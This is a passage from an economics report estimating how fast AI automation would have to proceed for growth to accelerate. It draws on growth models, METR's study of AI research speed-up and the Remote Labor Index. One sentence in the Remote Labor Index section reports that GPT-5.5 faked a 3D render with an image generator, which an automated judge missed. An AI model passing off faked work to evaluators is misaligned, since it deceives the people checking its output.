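Even a country willing to invest half its output couldn't turn all of that into working machines at once. In GATE, chips therefore become more expensive when the world buys them quickly. Firms also have to train staff and reorganise production, which takes time and people. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, call the result intangible capital and build a model in which a new technology brings no gains without it. In the model, measured productivity falls at first because firms divert resources from making goods, and it rises only as adoption proceeds. Early growth figures could therefore understate how much automation is under way.

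The same paper examines loans from large American banks. Since the start of 2023, investment credit to firms in industries that supply the AI build-out has grown about 6 percent more than credit to other borrowers at the same bank. The interest rates on their loans rose by 0.4 percentage points more. Capital has therefore become a little more expensive for these firms, but they have kept borrowing. This strain is mild compared with what the fast-growth models imply, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if investment had to double.

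### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an explicit price for capital in its model of the United States from 2026 to 2030, which sets σ at 0.5. Each task is divided into pieces of work, such as one contract review. AI does some of these and people do the rest. Five settings describe the technology: how much human work AI can affect, how often firms use it for that work, how much more productive it makes each piece of work, how often it works alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

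| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on each piece of work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
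| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The human-work rows weight tasks by 2024 pay. None of these settings is a forecast, and the paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios. At the paper's starting point in mid-2026, AI can affect 14 percent of human work, and firms use it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of human work.

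In the model, the supply of capital rises 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the cost of renting it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* gets this figure by halving a long-run estimate of about 6 percent, because an economy takes decades to adjust fully. The paper acknowledges that 3 percent is still a larger response than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. It justifies the figure on the grounds that automating office work mostly takes computing power, which firms can finance from around the world and build within a year or two.

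In the extreme scenario, the annual return on capital after wear and tear rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, and the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

### The extreme scenario as a share of all tasks

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that AI performs "nearly a third of the economy's work" in the extreme scenario, and the paper itself uses similar words. But the 30 percent is a share of only the work that people did in 2024, and it includes work that people still do with AI's help. AI does 27 percent on its own. The next table converts this to other bases (author's calculations).

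| Base of the count | Newly automated by AI | Done by all machines, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work people did in 2024 | 43% | 43% |
| All work people did in 2024 | 27% | 27% |
| All spending on tasks in 2024 | 16% | 56% |
| All tasks people once did by hand | 5% | 86% |

The third row multiplies 27 percent by labour's 60 percent share of income, which gives about 16 percent. The last row multiplies the same 27 percent by the 19 percent of tasks that machines weren't yet doing in Jones and Tonetti's count. This last figure is rough because it treats a share of pay as a share of tasks.

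On the broadest count of automation, the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent annual growth at about 86 percent automation. GATE grows by more than 20 percent a year at 85 percent automation, and Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration grows by 6 percent at 87 percent. All three have nearly the same level of automation, and again they differ mostly in how fast they automate. In the last year of the extreme scenario, machines take over about 14 percent of the remaining human work, more than eight times the historical rate.

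At that pace, the growth equation would give nearly 30 percentage points of growth from automation, about twice the amount in the scenario. The equation requires capital's share of income to stay steady, but here it rises from 40 to 55 percent. In this model, automated work costs a bit less than half of what a worker would have cost, and the higher price of capital offsets some of the saving.

We estimate that M is only about 1.8 here, meaning the economy gets about 1.8 times as much of each automated piece of work as it would have without AI. That is close to the M = 2 column in the first table, where scarce machines limit the gain even at moderate levels of automation. If the automated work were free, output would rise more than twice as much under the paper's equations, before allowing for unemployment.

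### When capital is harder to expand

The paper reruns the extreme scenario with the same amount of automation but different assumptions about how capital supply responds. All figures are for 2030, and changes are relative to an economy without AI.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental cost | GDP | Capital stock | Average wage | Return on capital | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
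| 1% | +21.3% | +33.5% | −9.2% | 10.3% | 41.2% |
| 3% (the paper's choice) | +32.4% | +56.3% | +9.7% | 8.3% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +67.1% | +18.3% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| No limit | +43.3% | +82.2% | +30.1% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

The gain in GDP doubles between the first row and the last, although AI does the same work in both. Wages vary even more. When capital is hard to expand, its owners receive the gains as higher returns, and the average worker ends up poorer than without AI. In the substantial scenario, the gain in GDP ranges only from 6.4 to 10 percent, which is consistent with machine supply mattering more when there is more automation.

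The same equations can show how much human work AI must do to raise output by 29 percent, before allowing for unemployment, if the extreme scenario's other settings stay the same. The share is 18 percent if capital is available without limit at today's return, 22 percent with the paper's assumption about capital supply, and 30 percent when that supply responds least (the author's own calculation). Scarce capital can therefore raise the share needed by about two thirds.

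Even the first row of the table may be too generous. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, puts GDP in the extreme scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2030, which means about $33.5 trillion without AI. Capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, so a capital stock 56 percent larger is an extra $66 trillion. The scenarios start to diverge in mid-2026, which leaves three and a half years to build it. That comes to about $19 trillion a year, or roughly half of American output, on top of the quarter or so that the country would invest anyway. The first row needs about $11 trillion a year, or a third of output. (These sums are the author's own.)

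The United States couldn't save that much by itself without drastically cutting consumption, so most of the money would have to come from abroad. The paper allows for foreign finance but doesn't calculate how much its extreme scenario would need. The scenario is therefore useful for showing what 27 percent automation could do if the capital were available, but much less convincing as a description of 2030.

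The cost of finance might also rise more than it does in the model. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. The model doesn't yet include this link between growth and the return on capital. According to its documentation, the link could raise the return substantially and will be added in a future version.

### What the scenarios leave out

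The model treats computing power, office buildings and lorries as a single kind of capital. That probably makes fast growth look too easy if chips or electricity run short, since surplus offices can't replace them. It might also make growth look too hard, because firms can build data centres faster than they can build most other things.

Anthropic's model also leaves out demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, point out that workers spend a larger part of their income than owners of capital do. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, total spending may fall and cause a slump, even though the economy could produce more. In their model, looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. The risk of a slump complicates the case for more saving, because firms have little reason to build machines if nobody buys what the machines make. Anthropic's model also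 omits the extra demand from building data centres, an effect in the other direction that several economists raised when they reviewed it.

Other omissions make the scenarios too cautious. In them, AI affects only cognitive work and robotics doesn't advance rapidly, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Machines also don't get better at tasks they already did before 2024. In Jones and Tonetti's account of American history, such improvement produced most of the gain from automation, and the paper presenting the scenarios acknowledges that it could matter for both growth and labour's share.

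According to Anthropic, some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

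## Does automating research lower the share needed?

Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author) estimates in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that research and development makes up only about 3 percent of the economy. Automating all of it would hardly change the automated share of the economy's work. If that were enough to set off fast growth, the share needed would be far lower than in any model so far.

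Published answers differ widely, even between two papers co-written by Anton Korinek. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which growth explodes within six years once AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030.

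### Once around the loop

In Jones and Tonetti's model, higher output pays for more research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output again. An index, Φ (phi), measures the strength of this loop:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) · (θL + θK · c/(1 − c))

The first part, λ/(1 − φ), reflects how hard ideas are to find. It is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones and Tonetti set it at one third. θL and θK are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. Capital's long-run share of income, c, is about 36 percent. Multiplying by c weights the improvement in machines by their importance in production, and dividing by 1 − c accounts for the extra output that goes into building more machines.

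The table follows a 1 percent rise in output once around the loop (the intermediate steps are the author's own arithmetic).

| Result of 1 percent more output | Private business | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | +1% | +1% |
| Stock of ideas | +0.33% | +0.33% |
| People's productivity | +0.17% | +0.17% |
| Machines' productivity | +1.4% | +3.3% |
| Output, before reinvestment | +0.6% | +1.3% |
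| Output, after reinvestment | +0.95% | +2.06% |

The last row is Φ. In the private-business calibration, the first 1 percent leads to another 0.95 percent, then 0.90, then 0.86, and the series adds up to 20 percent. In the computer calibration, the first 1 percent leads to another 2.06 percent, then 4.2, then 8.7, and the total grows without limit.

When Φ is below 1, growth settles at a rate that depends on population growth, n:

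long-run growth per person = Φ · n/(1 − Φ)

With n at 1 percent a year and Φ at 0.95, this gives the 19 percent a year that the slow calibration approaches over a very long time. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes even if the population is constant. When Φ is exactly 1, growth is steady if the population is constant and explodes if the population is growing.

The 19 percent depends heavily on Φ and population growth. It would fall to 9 percent at a Φ of 0.90 and to zero with no population growth. The paper also seems to misprint μ, the steepness of the line of remaining tasks. Capital's long-run share is 1/(μ(1 − σ)), so the printed μ of 3.46 would make the share 41 percent instead of 36. It would also raise Φ to 1.13 in private business, and growth would eventually explode even in the slow calibration. A μ of 3.93 fits both the 36 percent and the two published values of Φ. The paper lists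 3.93 next to 3.46 as the value of a different parameter, so Jones and Tonetti probably swapped the two in print. If so, halving the tasks left to people takes a 15-fold improvement in machines rather than 11-fold.

Automation matters to the loop because it keeps c from falling. If machines improved but took over no new tasks, Baumol's cost disease would push capital's share towards zero, and Φ would drop to 0.17. If the remaining tasks were only half as steep, Φ would be about 3.8 in the private-business calibration, well above its value in the computer calibration. Both figures are the author's own. So Bayesian Investor's objection that general-purpose AI will flatten the tail of hard tasks matters even more for the loop than how fast machines improve.

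Jones and Tonetti also link Φ to the growth equation. Φ is roughly the sum of 0.5 and x/(1 − σ), divided by total output growth of 3 percent a year. An automation rate (x) of 1.7 percent gives a Φ of about 1, and a rate of 4 percent gives about 2. If ChatGPT overestimated the historical rate by a factor of two and the other figures hold, Φ is 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3 percent a year, so the loop wouldn't speed up growth.

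### Why strong feedback takes decades

A Φ of 2.06 sounds as if it should cause an explosion almost at once. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the wait:

years until income becomes infinite = 1/((Φ − 1) · g)

Here g is the starting growth rate, 4.2 percent a year in the computer calibration, and the wait is 23 years. Under this formula, the growth rate takes 11 years to double to 8.4 percent, which is about half the wait. It then doubles again in under 6 years, and a third time in under 3.

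The full model takes about 40 years because its economy has to accumulate both ideas and capital, which the formula treats as one stock. From the start, the remaining human tasks also hold growth to less than half the pace at which machines gain on people.

In this model, research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so it can't be automated sooner than other work. That is a strong assumption for AI companies, which are trying to automate their own research first.

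### When software research goes first

Davidson and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, research happens in several sectors, and progress in one can speed up research in the others, creating a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. This is the same kind of test as whether Φ exceeds 1, except that several loops can contribute.

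Even a fairly weak connection between software and the rest of the economy can determine whether growth explodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent more research effort makes software 0.8 percent better. If AI does all the software research, better software means more research effort, so the next round adds 0.64 percent, the one after that 0.51 percent, and the process fades. Now suppose that better software also helps engineers design chips and raises output, which pays for more computing power, and that these effects add another 0.3 percent to research effort for every 1 percent added in the previous round. Each round is then 1.1 times as large as the last, and growth explodes.

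In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth accelerates when 100 percent of software research and 5 percent of other sectors are automated. Even if all research were software research, and the 5 percent applied to the whole of the remaining economy, machines would have newly taken over less than 8 percent of today's work, measured by spending (this report's calculation). This is the smallest share required in any result described so far.

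Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". This condition matters because automating a fixed share of tasks gives only a limited gain. If σ is 0.5 within a research field, making 5 percent of its tasks free speeds the field up by at most 11 percent, even when the whole research budget moves to the other 95 percent. A one-time gain of that size can't keep a feedback loop going for long, so the automated share has to keep rising. An explosion could begin at 8 percent, but machines would be doing much more than that by the time growth was explosive.

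### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones asks how much of the research AI must do to make progress ten times faster. He chose tenfold because growth after the industrial revolution was 10 to 20 times faster than before 1700. He considers a laboratory, or a whole field, that divides a fixed budget among many tasks. In his main example, machines already do half the tasks and receive a third of the spending, and σ is 0.5.

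The table applies his formula. Some of the values are his and the rest are this report's calculations.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are infinitely good | Improvement in machines needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | impossible |
| 25% | 4 times | impossible |
| 50% | 9 times | impossible |
| 60% | 14 times | about 100 times |
| 80% | 56 times | about 10 times |
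| 90% | 225 times | about 6 times |
| 100% | unlimited | about 4 times |

AI has to take over 53 percent of human research tasks before it can speed up research tenfold, however capable it is. Past that point, taking over more tasks greatly reduces how capable it has to be. Benjamin Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of AI systems working as expert researchers. If more than half of the human work in a field has to happen outside the computer, these systems can't speed it up tenfold.

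Laboratories spend some of their money for machines on equipment that AI can't replace, such as microscopes and particle accelerators. If half of the tasks that machines do now need such equipment, and AI can do only the other half, infinitely good AI raises the pace of progress by 44 percent instead of 125 percent.

These results assume that when AI makes some tasks free, a laboratory can spend its whole budget on the others, at unchanged wages and prices. A single laboratory can do that by hiring, but all laboratories together can't hire more experienced cancer biologists than there are. If the resources for the remaining tasks stayed fixed, AI would have to take over 85 percent of human research tasks, rather than 53 percent, for a tenfold speed-up (the author's own arithmetic). The true figure is probably in between, and closer to 85 percent if the change is sudden.

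Ahmadpoor and Jones provide some direct evidence for σ = 0.5. They estimated how the inputs of different team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found complementarity in all of them, with a median σ of about 0.5. The study varied people, not machines, so it is weaker evidence of how AI and people combine. Benjamin Jones also argues that computers already run regressions far faster than economists could by hand, yet progress in economics hasn't sped up dramatically.

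He also describes a "double bottleneck". Research has its own bottlenecks, and its results feed into an economy whose sectors depend on one another. If research raises productivity by 10 percent a year in half the economy and by 1 percent in the other half, overall growth starts at 5.5 percent. With σ at 0.5, spending shifts towards the slow half, and growth falls to 3.7 percent after 20 years and about 2 percent after 50 (the author's own calculation). To sustain fast growth, AI would have to speed up research in most fields, including those where experiments on patients take years.

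Davidson and colleagues seem to disagree with Benjamin Jones about whether a little automation is enough because they measure different things. Jones's formula gives the immediate speed-up and leaves out any feedback from faster research to better AI, while the result from Davidson and colleagues depends on that feedback building up. If the feedback works as they describe, 5 percent automation would be a stage on the way to the high shares in Jones's table.

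### Why Anthropic's model finds so little

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, research receives a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so AI increases research only by making the whole economy larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research are both 32 percent higher in 2030 than they would be without AI. If research stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent larger. But the gain takes decades to build up, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger.

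The paper calls its estimate "likely a lower bound", mainly because new ideas in its model make people more productive at everything they do but don't help AI take over more tasks. The scenarios set the path of AI's abilities in advance, including any effect of AI improving itself. Without feedback from new ideas to automation, the model can't produce an explosion of the kind that Davidson and colleagues describe.

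The paper's result is small mostly because it assumes that research grows only as fast as GDP, not because ideas are too slow to matter by 2030. Under the same equations, if research input rose tenfold in mid-2026 and stayed there, the stock of ideas would be about 24 percent higher by the start of 2030 (the author's own calculation, with ideas otherwise growing by 1 percent a year). That would add roughly 6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

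A tenfold increase across all fields in 2026 is not a realistic alternative. But 32 percent looks low for the extreme scenario, because AI does almost half of all cognitive work in that scenario and research is more cognitive than most jobs.

### Evidence from one company

AI is most likely to speed up research in AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

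Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Its size is less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and dropping to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

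Doubling the pace of research is well short of what Davidson and colleagues require. Under Benjamin Jones's formula, with σ at 0.5, a laboratory would double its pace if AI made 29 percent of its spending free, whereas the Davidson simulation has AI doing all software research. The 29 percent is this report's estimate and assumes that benchmark scores track the pace of research. A doubling also doesn't show that each improvement in AI leads to a larger one, as a self-reinforcing loop would require. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz infers from this that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year.

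Even if he is right, that would supply only part of what the whole economy needs. AI research is unusually easy to automate, because most of it happens on computers and researchers can use benchmarks to grade the results within hours. Results take much longer in drug research, which depends on how patients respond, and in construction, where buildings have to go up first. METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and much of the work elsewhere in the economy has none.

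In the computer industry, output per unit of labour grew by 15 percent a year for three decades, but American economic growth stayed near 2 percent. Faster AI research would have a larger effect if it produced machines that could do most other jobs, including research in other fields. Davidson and colleagues model this possibility. METR's measurement of how fast the models are improving at one company doesn't show how fast other laboratories and firms will hand over their work to the models.

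## How fast would automation have to go, and is that likely?

For growth to speed up across the whole economy, firms in every industry have to hand over work to machines faster than they did in the past. The growth equation, turned around, shows how much faster. If people get half a percent better at their tasks each year and other productivity doesn't change, then

x = (1 − σ) · (growth in output per worker − 0.5)

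Here x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table gives x for three growth rates, and the share of today's human tasks that machines would take over in ten years at that pace (the author's arithmetic).

| Growth a year | x at σ = 0.3 | x at σ = 0.5 | Human tasks automated in ten years, σ = 0.3 | Human tasks automated in ten years, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
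| 5% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 27% | 20% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 49% | 38% |
| 30% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 87% | 77% |

The historical rate of automation in American private business is 1.7 percent a year, or 16 percent in ten years. At σ = 0.3, growth of 5 percent needs nearly twice that rate, which is about as fast as the software industry automated between 1987 and 2017. Growth of 10 percent needs four times the historical rate. The computer industry, the fastest sector Jones and Tonetti measured, automated at a little over 4 percent a year. For 10 percent growth, the whole economy, including hospitals and building sites, would have to automate about 60 percent faster than the computer industry did. For 30 percent growth, it would have to automate five times as fast as the computer industry did.

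(The equation adds up rates at a single instant. Because growth compounds, an economy that ends the year 30 percent larger needs an x of about 18 percent, the figure given earlier for Bayesian Investor's forecast.)

The requirements at σ = 0.5 look lower than they really are. If σ is 0.5, past automation and people's own improvement should have produced growth of 3.9 percent a year, but output per unit of labour grew by only 2.3 percent, so something must have held growth down by 1.6 points a year. If that continues, growth of 10 percent needs an x of 5.6 percent, not 4.8. The same correction at σ = 0.3 raises the requirement only from 6.7 to 7.1 percent.

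The supply of machines also has to keep up. If capital stays worth 3.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, growing 5 percent a year requires investing 35 percent of output, and growing 10 percent requires a little over half. The United States invests about a quarter of its output. Growing 30 percent would require more than the country's entire output, so it's possible only if machines become much better or cheaper.

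Without robots, AI also can't automate tasks this fast for long, because it would run out of cognitive tasks. Suppose half of the remaining human tasks are cognitive and machines take over the other half at the historical rate. At σ = 0.3, the cognitive tasks would run out after about 14 years of 10 percent growth or 4 years of 30 percent growth. At 5 percent growth, they would last nearly 50 years.

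### Why it could go that fast

Earlier machines mostly did one job each. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they retrained for. AI developers, however, are trying to automate intelligence in general, and a system that could do all of today's remote work could probably learn new jobs as they appear.

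If that is right, the past is a poor guide to x. Inventors had to design the combine harvester, the welding robot and the spreadsheet separately, but a single new AI model can become good enough at hundreds of tasks in the same month. New human tasks would also slow automation less, because AI could take them over soon after people started doing them.

The best evidence for this kind of speed comes from the index that Mazeika and colleagues built at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable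 client would accept it.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more tools, time and feedback, rather than from better models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. These gains count too, because a firm could set up its agents the same way.

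### What 41 percent means

In 13 months, the share of projects that the best agent failed fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. If the index measured the share of human work that machines do, x would be about 47 percent a year and growth, according to the growth equation, would exceed 60 percent (the author's own arithmetic). Nothing close to that has happened, so the index must measure something else.

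It measures what AI can do on some kinds of remote work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take time to judge, such as moving a website up the search rankings. They also made sure that the brief and files contained everything the agent needed, whereas in an office, finding out what the client wants can be most of the job.

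The index also scores whole projects, so it can jump when the underlying skills improve only moderately. If every project had ten steps and one bad step ruined it, an agent that got each step right 69 percent of the time would complete 2.5 percent of projects, and one that got each step right 91.5 percent of the time would complete about 41 percent. In October 2025 AI could already do far more than 2.5 percent of the steps, so the low score understated how much work was already partly automated, and the later jump exaggerates how much has changed since.

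Cost matters as well, because firms automate only when the machine is cheaper. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5. A firm that spent the full amount every time and got usable work from 15.8 percent of attempts would pay about $950 for each usable project, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. At 41.3 percent and the same spending, it would pay about $360. So the improvement between July and November may have made AI cheaper than a freelancer, at least for larger projects.

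Someone still has to check which attempts succeeded. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead of human evaluators, the judge overstated the success rate of the newest models by a factor of two or three. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a render of a bathroom, and a judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice. Checking can be quick, though. In the original study, people took about 11 minutes per project, although they had a professional's version to compare it with.

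On the index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, whereas METR's graph of AI completing longer and longer tasks, which Bayesian Investor relies on, suggests that AI will automate long tasks last. The agents could do hours' worth of digital art or coding in minutes but couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. The hardest tasks to automate may therefore include many short, ordinary ones found in almost every job, which would make it harder to automate whole jobs quickly.

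Epoch AI found something similar when it tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met about two thirds of the requirements. But the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model can meet two thirds of the requirements and still automate none of the tasks, if someone has to redo or repair each one.

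### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think economic growth above 10 percent a year is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

Moll and Imas advise people to think about the level of output before its growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, and one that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. At σ = 0.3, doubling output per worker in 15 years means automating about 35 percent of today's human tasks, and a tenfold rise means automating about 79 percent. Automation at its historical pace would cover 23 percent in that time (author's calculations). Even the baseline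 of Moll and Imas, the sceptics in this debate, is therefore a big break with the past.

They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what gets automated, instead of on messy jobs, goods whose value lies in human contact, or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
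4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The first assumption is the condition in the table at the start of this section, and it's the hardest to meet. The second largely depends on it, because Baumol's cost disease means that spending on automated work holds up only if more tasks are automated. If x were 7 percent a year, messy jobs would be automated quickly, and spending would shift to automated work. If some messy jobs couldn't be automated, both assumptions would fail.

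The third, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul 2026), argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, and AI innovation might then not earn enough to cover its costs. If investment rose from a quarter of output to a little over half, as in the figures above, consumption would initially fall by more than a third. At 10 percent growth, it would return to its old level within about five years. Firms could wait that long if they expected the growth, but if they doubted it they might not invest, which would prevent the growth.

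Cyber incidents would have to be extraordinarily severe to have much direct effect on growth. Losses equal to 5 percent of output every year would lower growth in the year they began, but after that the economy would grow at its previous rate from a lower level. The indirect harm could be greater, because a bank or hospital that has suffered one serious attack may refuse to give AI agents access to its systems for years, which would lower x.

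The fifth assumption isn't strictly necessary. At σ = 0.3, an x of 6.7 percent gives growth of 10 percent without any explosion in technology, and Korinek and Suh's economy grows by 18 percent a year through automation and investment alone. But research may have to provide machines good enough to reach that x. In Jones and Tonetti's model, where each halving of human tasks takes a huge improvement in machines, growth of 10 percent would require machines to improve 13 to 16 percentage points a year faster than people (this report's calculation, using both of the paper's values for the steepness of the remaining tasks). Historically, the difference has been 3.6 points, and 9.5 in the computer industry. It's hard to see where such gains would come from if AI didn't speed up research. If general-purpose AI makes the remaining tasks less steep, much smaller gains would be enough.

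The five assumptions aren't independent, and at least one isn't always needed, so the length of the list makes the case against double-digit growth look stronger than it is. If they were independent and each 70 percent likely, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. The case against double-digit growth depends mostly on the first assumption.

### A bet on 15 percent

Moll, though not Imas, has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. AI systems don't count as people, even if official statistics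 someday include them in the population.

MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if it has a 20 percent chance of winning. But the bettors are five people who chose to bet against each other, so the odds are weak evidence of what economists in general believe.

The bet sets a higher growth threshold than the article does. If output per person grew by 14 percent every year until 2033, Moll would win the bet, even though he and Imas would be badly wrong about double-digit growth. But MacAskill needs only one year of fast enough growth to win. At σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over about 9 percent of the remaining human tasks in that year, provided that capital also grew by 15 percent. If capital grew only at its usual pace, they would have to take over about 22 percent, even if they did the new tasks for a twelfth of what a worker costs (author's calculations).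 A country can't easily expand its capital by 15 percent in a year, so Moll seems more likely to win.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists published estimates of how much AI will add to growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The estimates are answers to different questions. The lowest comes from Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and save about 27 percent of labour costs on each. That is an automation rate of roughly half a percent of tasks a year. The highest comes from the GATE model. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, one of its developers, as saying that he doesn't personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

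In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5 percent, only slightly more than the 2 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict for the medium run. Yet the average economist put the chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent. Moderate progress includes robots that wash dishes as fast as people and AI that can do almost any five-day freelance programming job.

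Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen under rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and doing them as cheaply and reliably. In that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected about 4 percent. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent, and attributed about half of the decline to AI.

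Those forecasts are hard to reconcile with the scenario. If the number of workers stays about the same, because lower participation offsets population growth, 4 percent growth implies an x of about 2.5 percent at σ = 0.3. Tighter bottlenecks can't explain much of the gap: even at σ = 0, x would be at most 3.5 percent, and people would still be doing half of today's human tasks 20 years later (again the author's own arithmetic, with capital keeping pace). So the experts seem to expect firms to leave at least half of this work to people for 20 years, although machines could do most of it equally well at the same cost. Regulation, habit and customers who prefer people could delay adoption, and Karger and colleagues told respondents to consider such delays, but 20 years is a long time for firms to pass up cheaper machines. It seems more likely that many respondents started from 2 percent growth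 and adjusted upwards by an amount that felt reasonable.

In the survey, most of the disagreement about AI and growth came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, so better AI benchmarks alone are unlikely to settle the argument. Cunningham, by contrast, has argued that people disagree mainly because they have different views of how fast AI will progress.

### Where the economy stood in 2026

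Official evidence shows a boom in building AI but little effect so far from using it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effect on productivity appeared small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the causes probably predate generative AI. Effects on employment were also small and mixed, with some signs of an effect on early-career workers. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will probably eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

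By November, Jason Furman saw signs of a small productivity gain "if you squint". *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. This spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because about three quarters of the spending above the old trend went on imports. That estimate excludes anything the data centres might help people produce.

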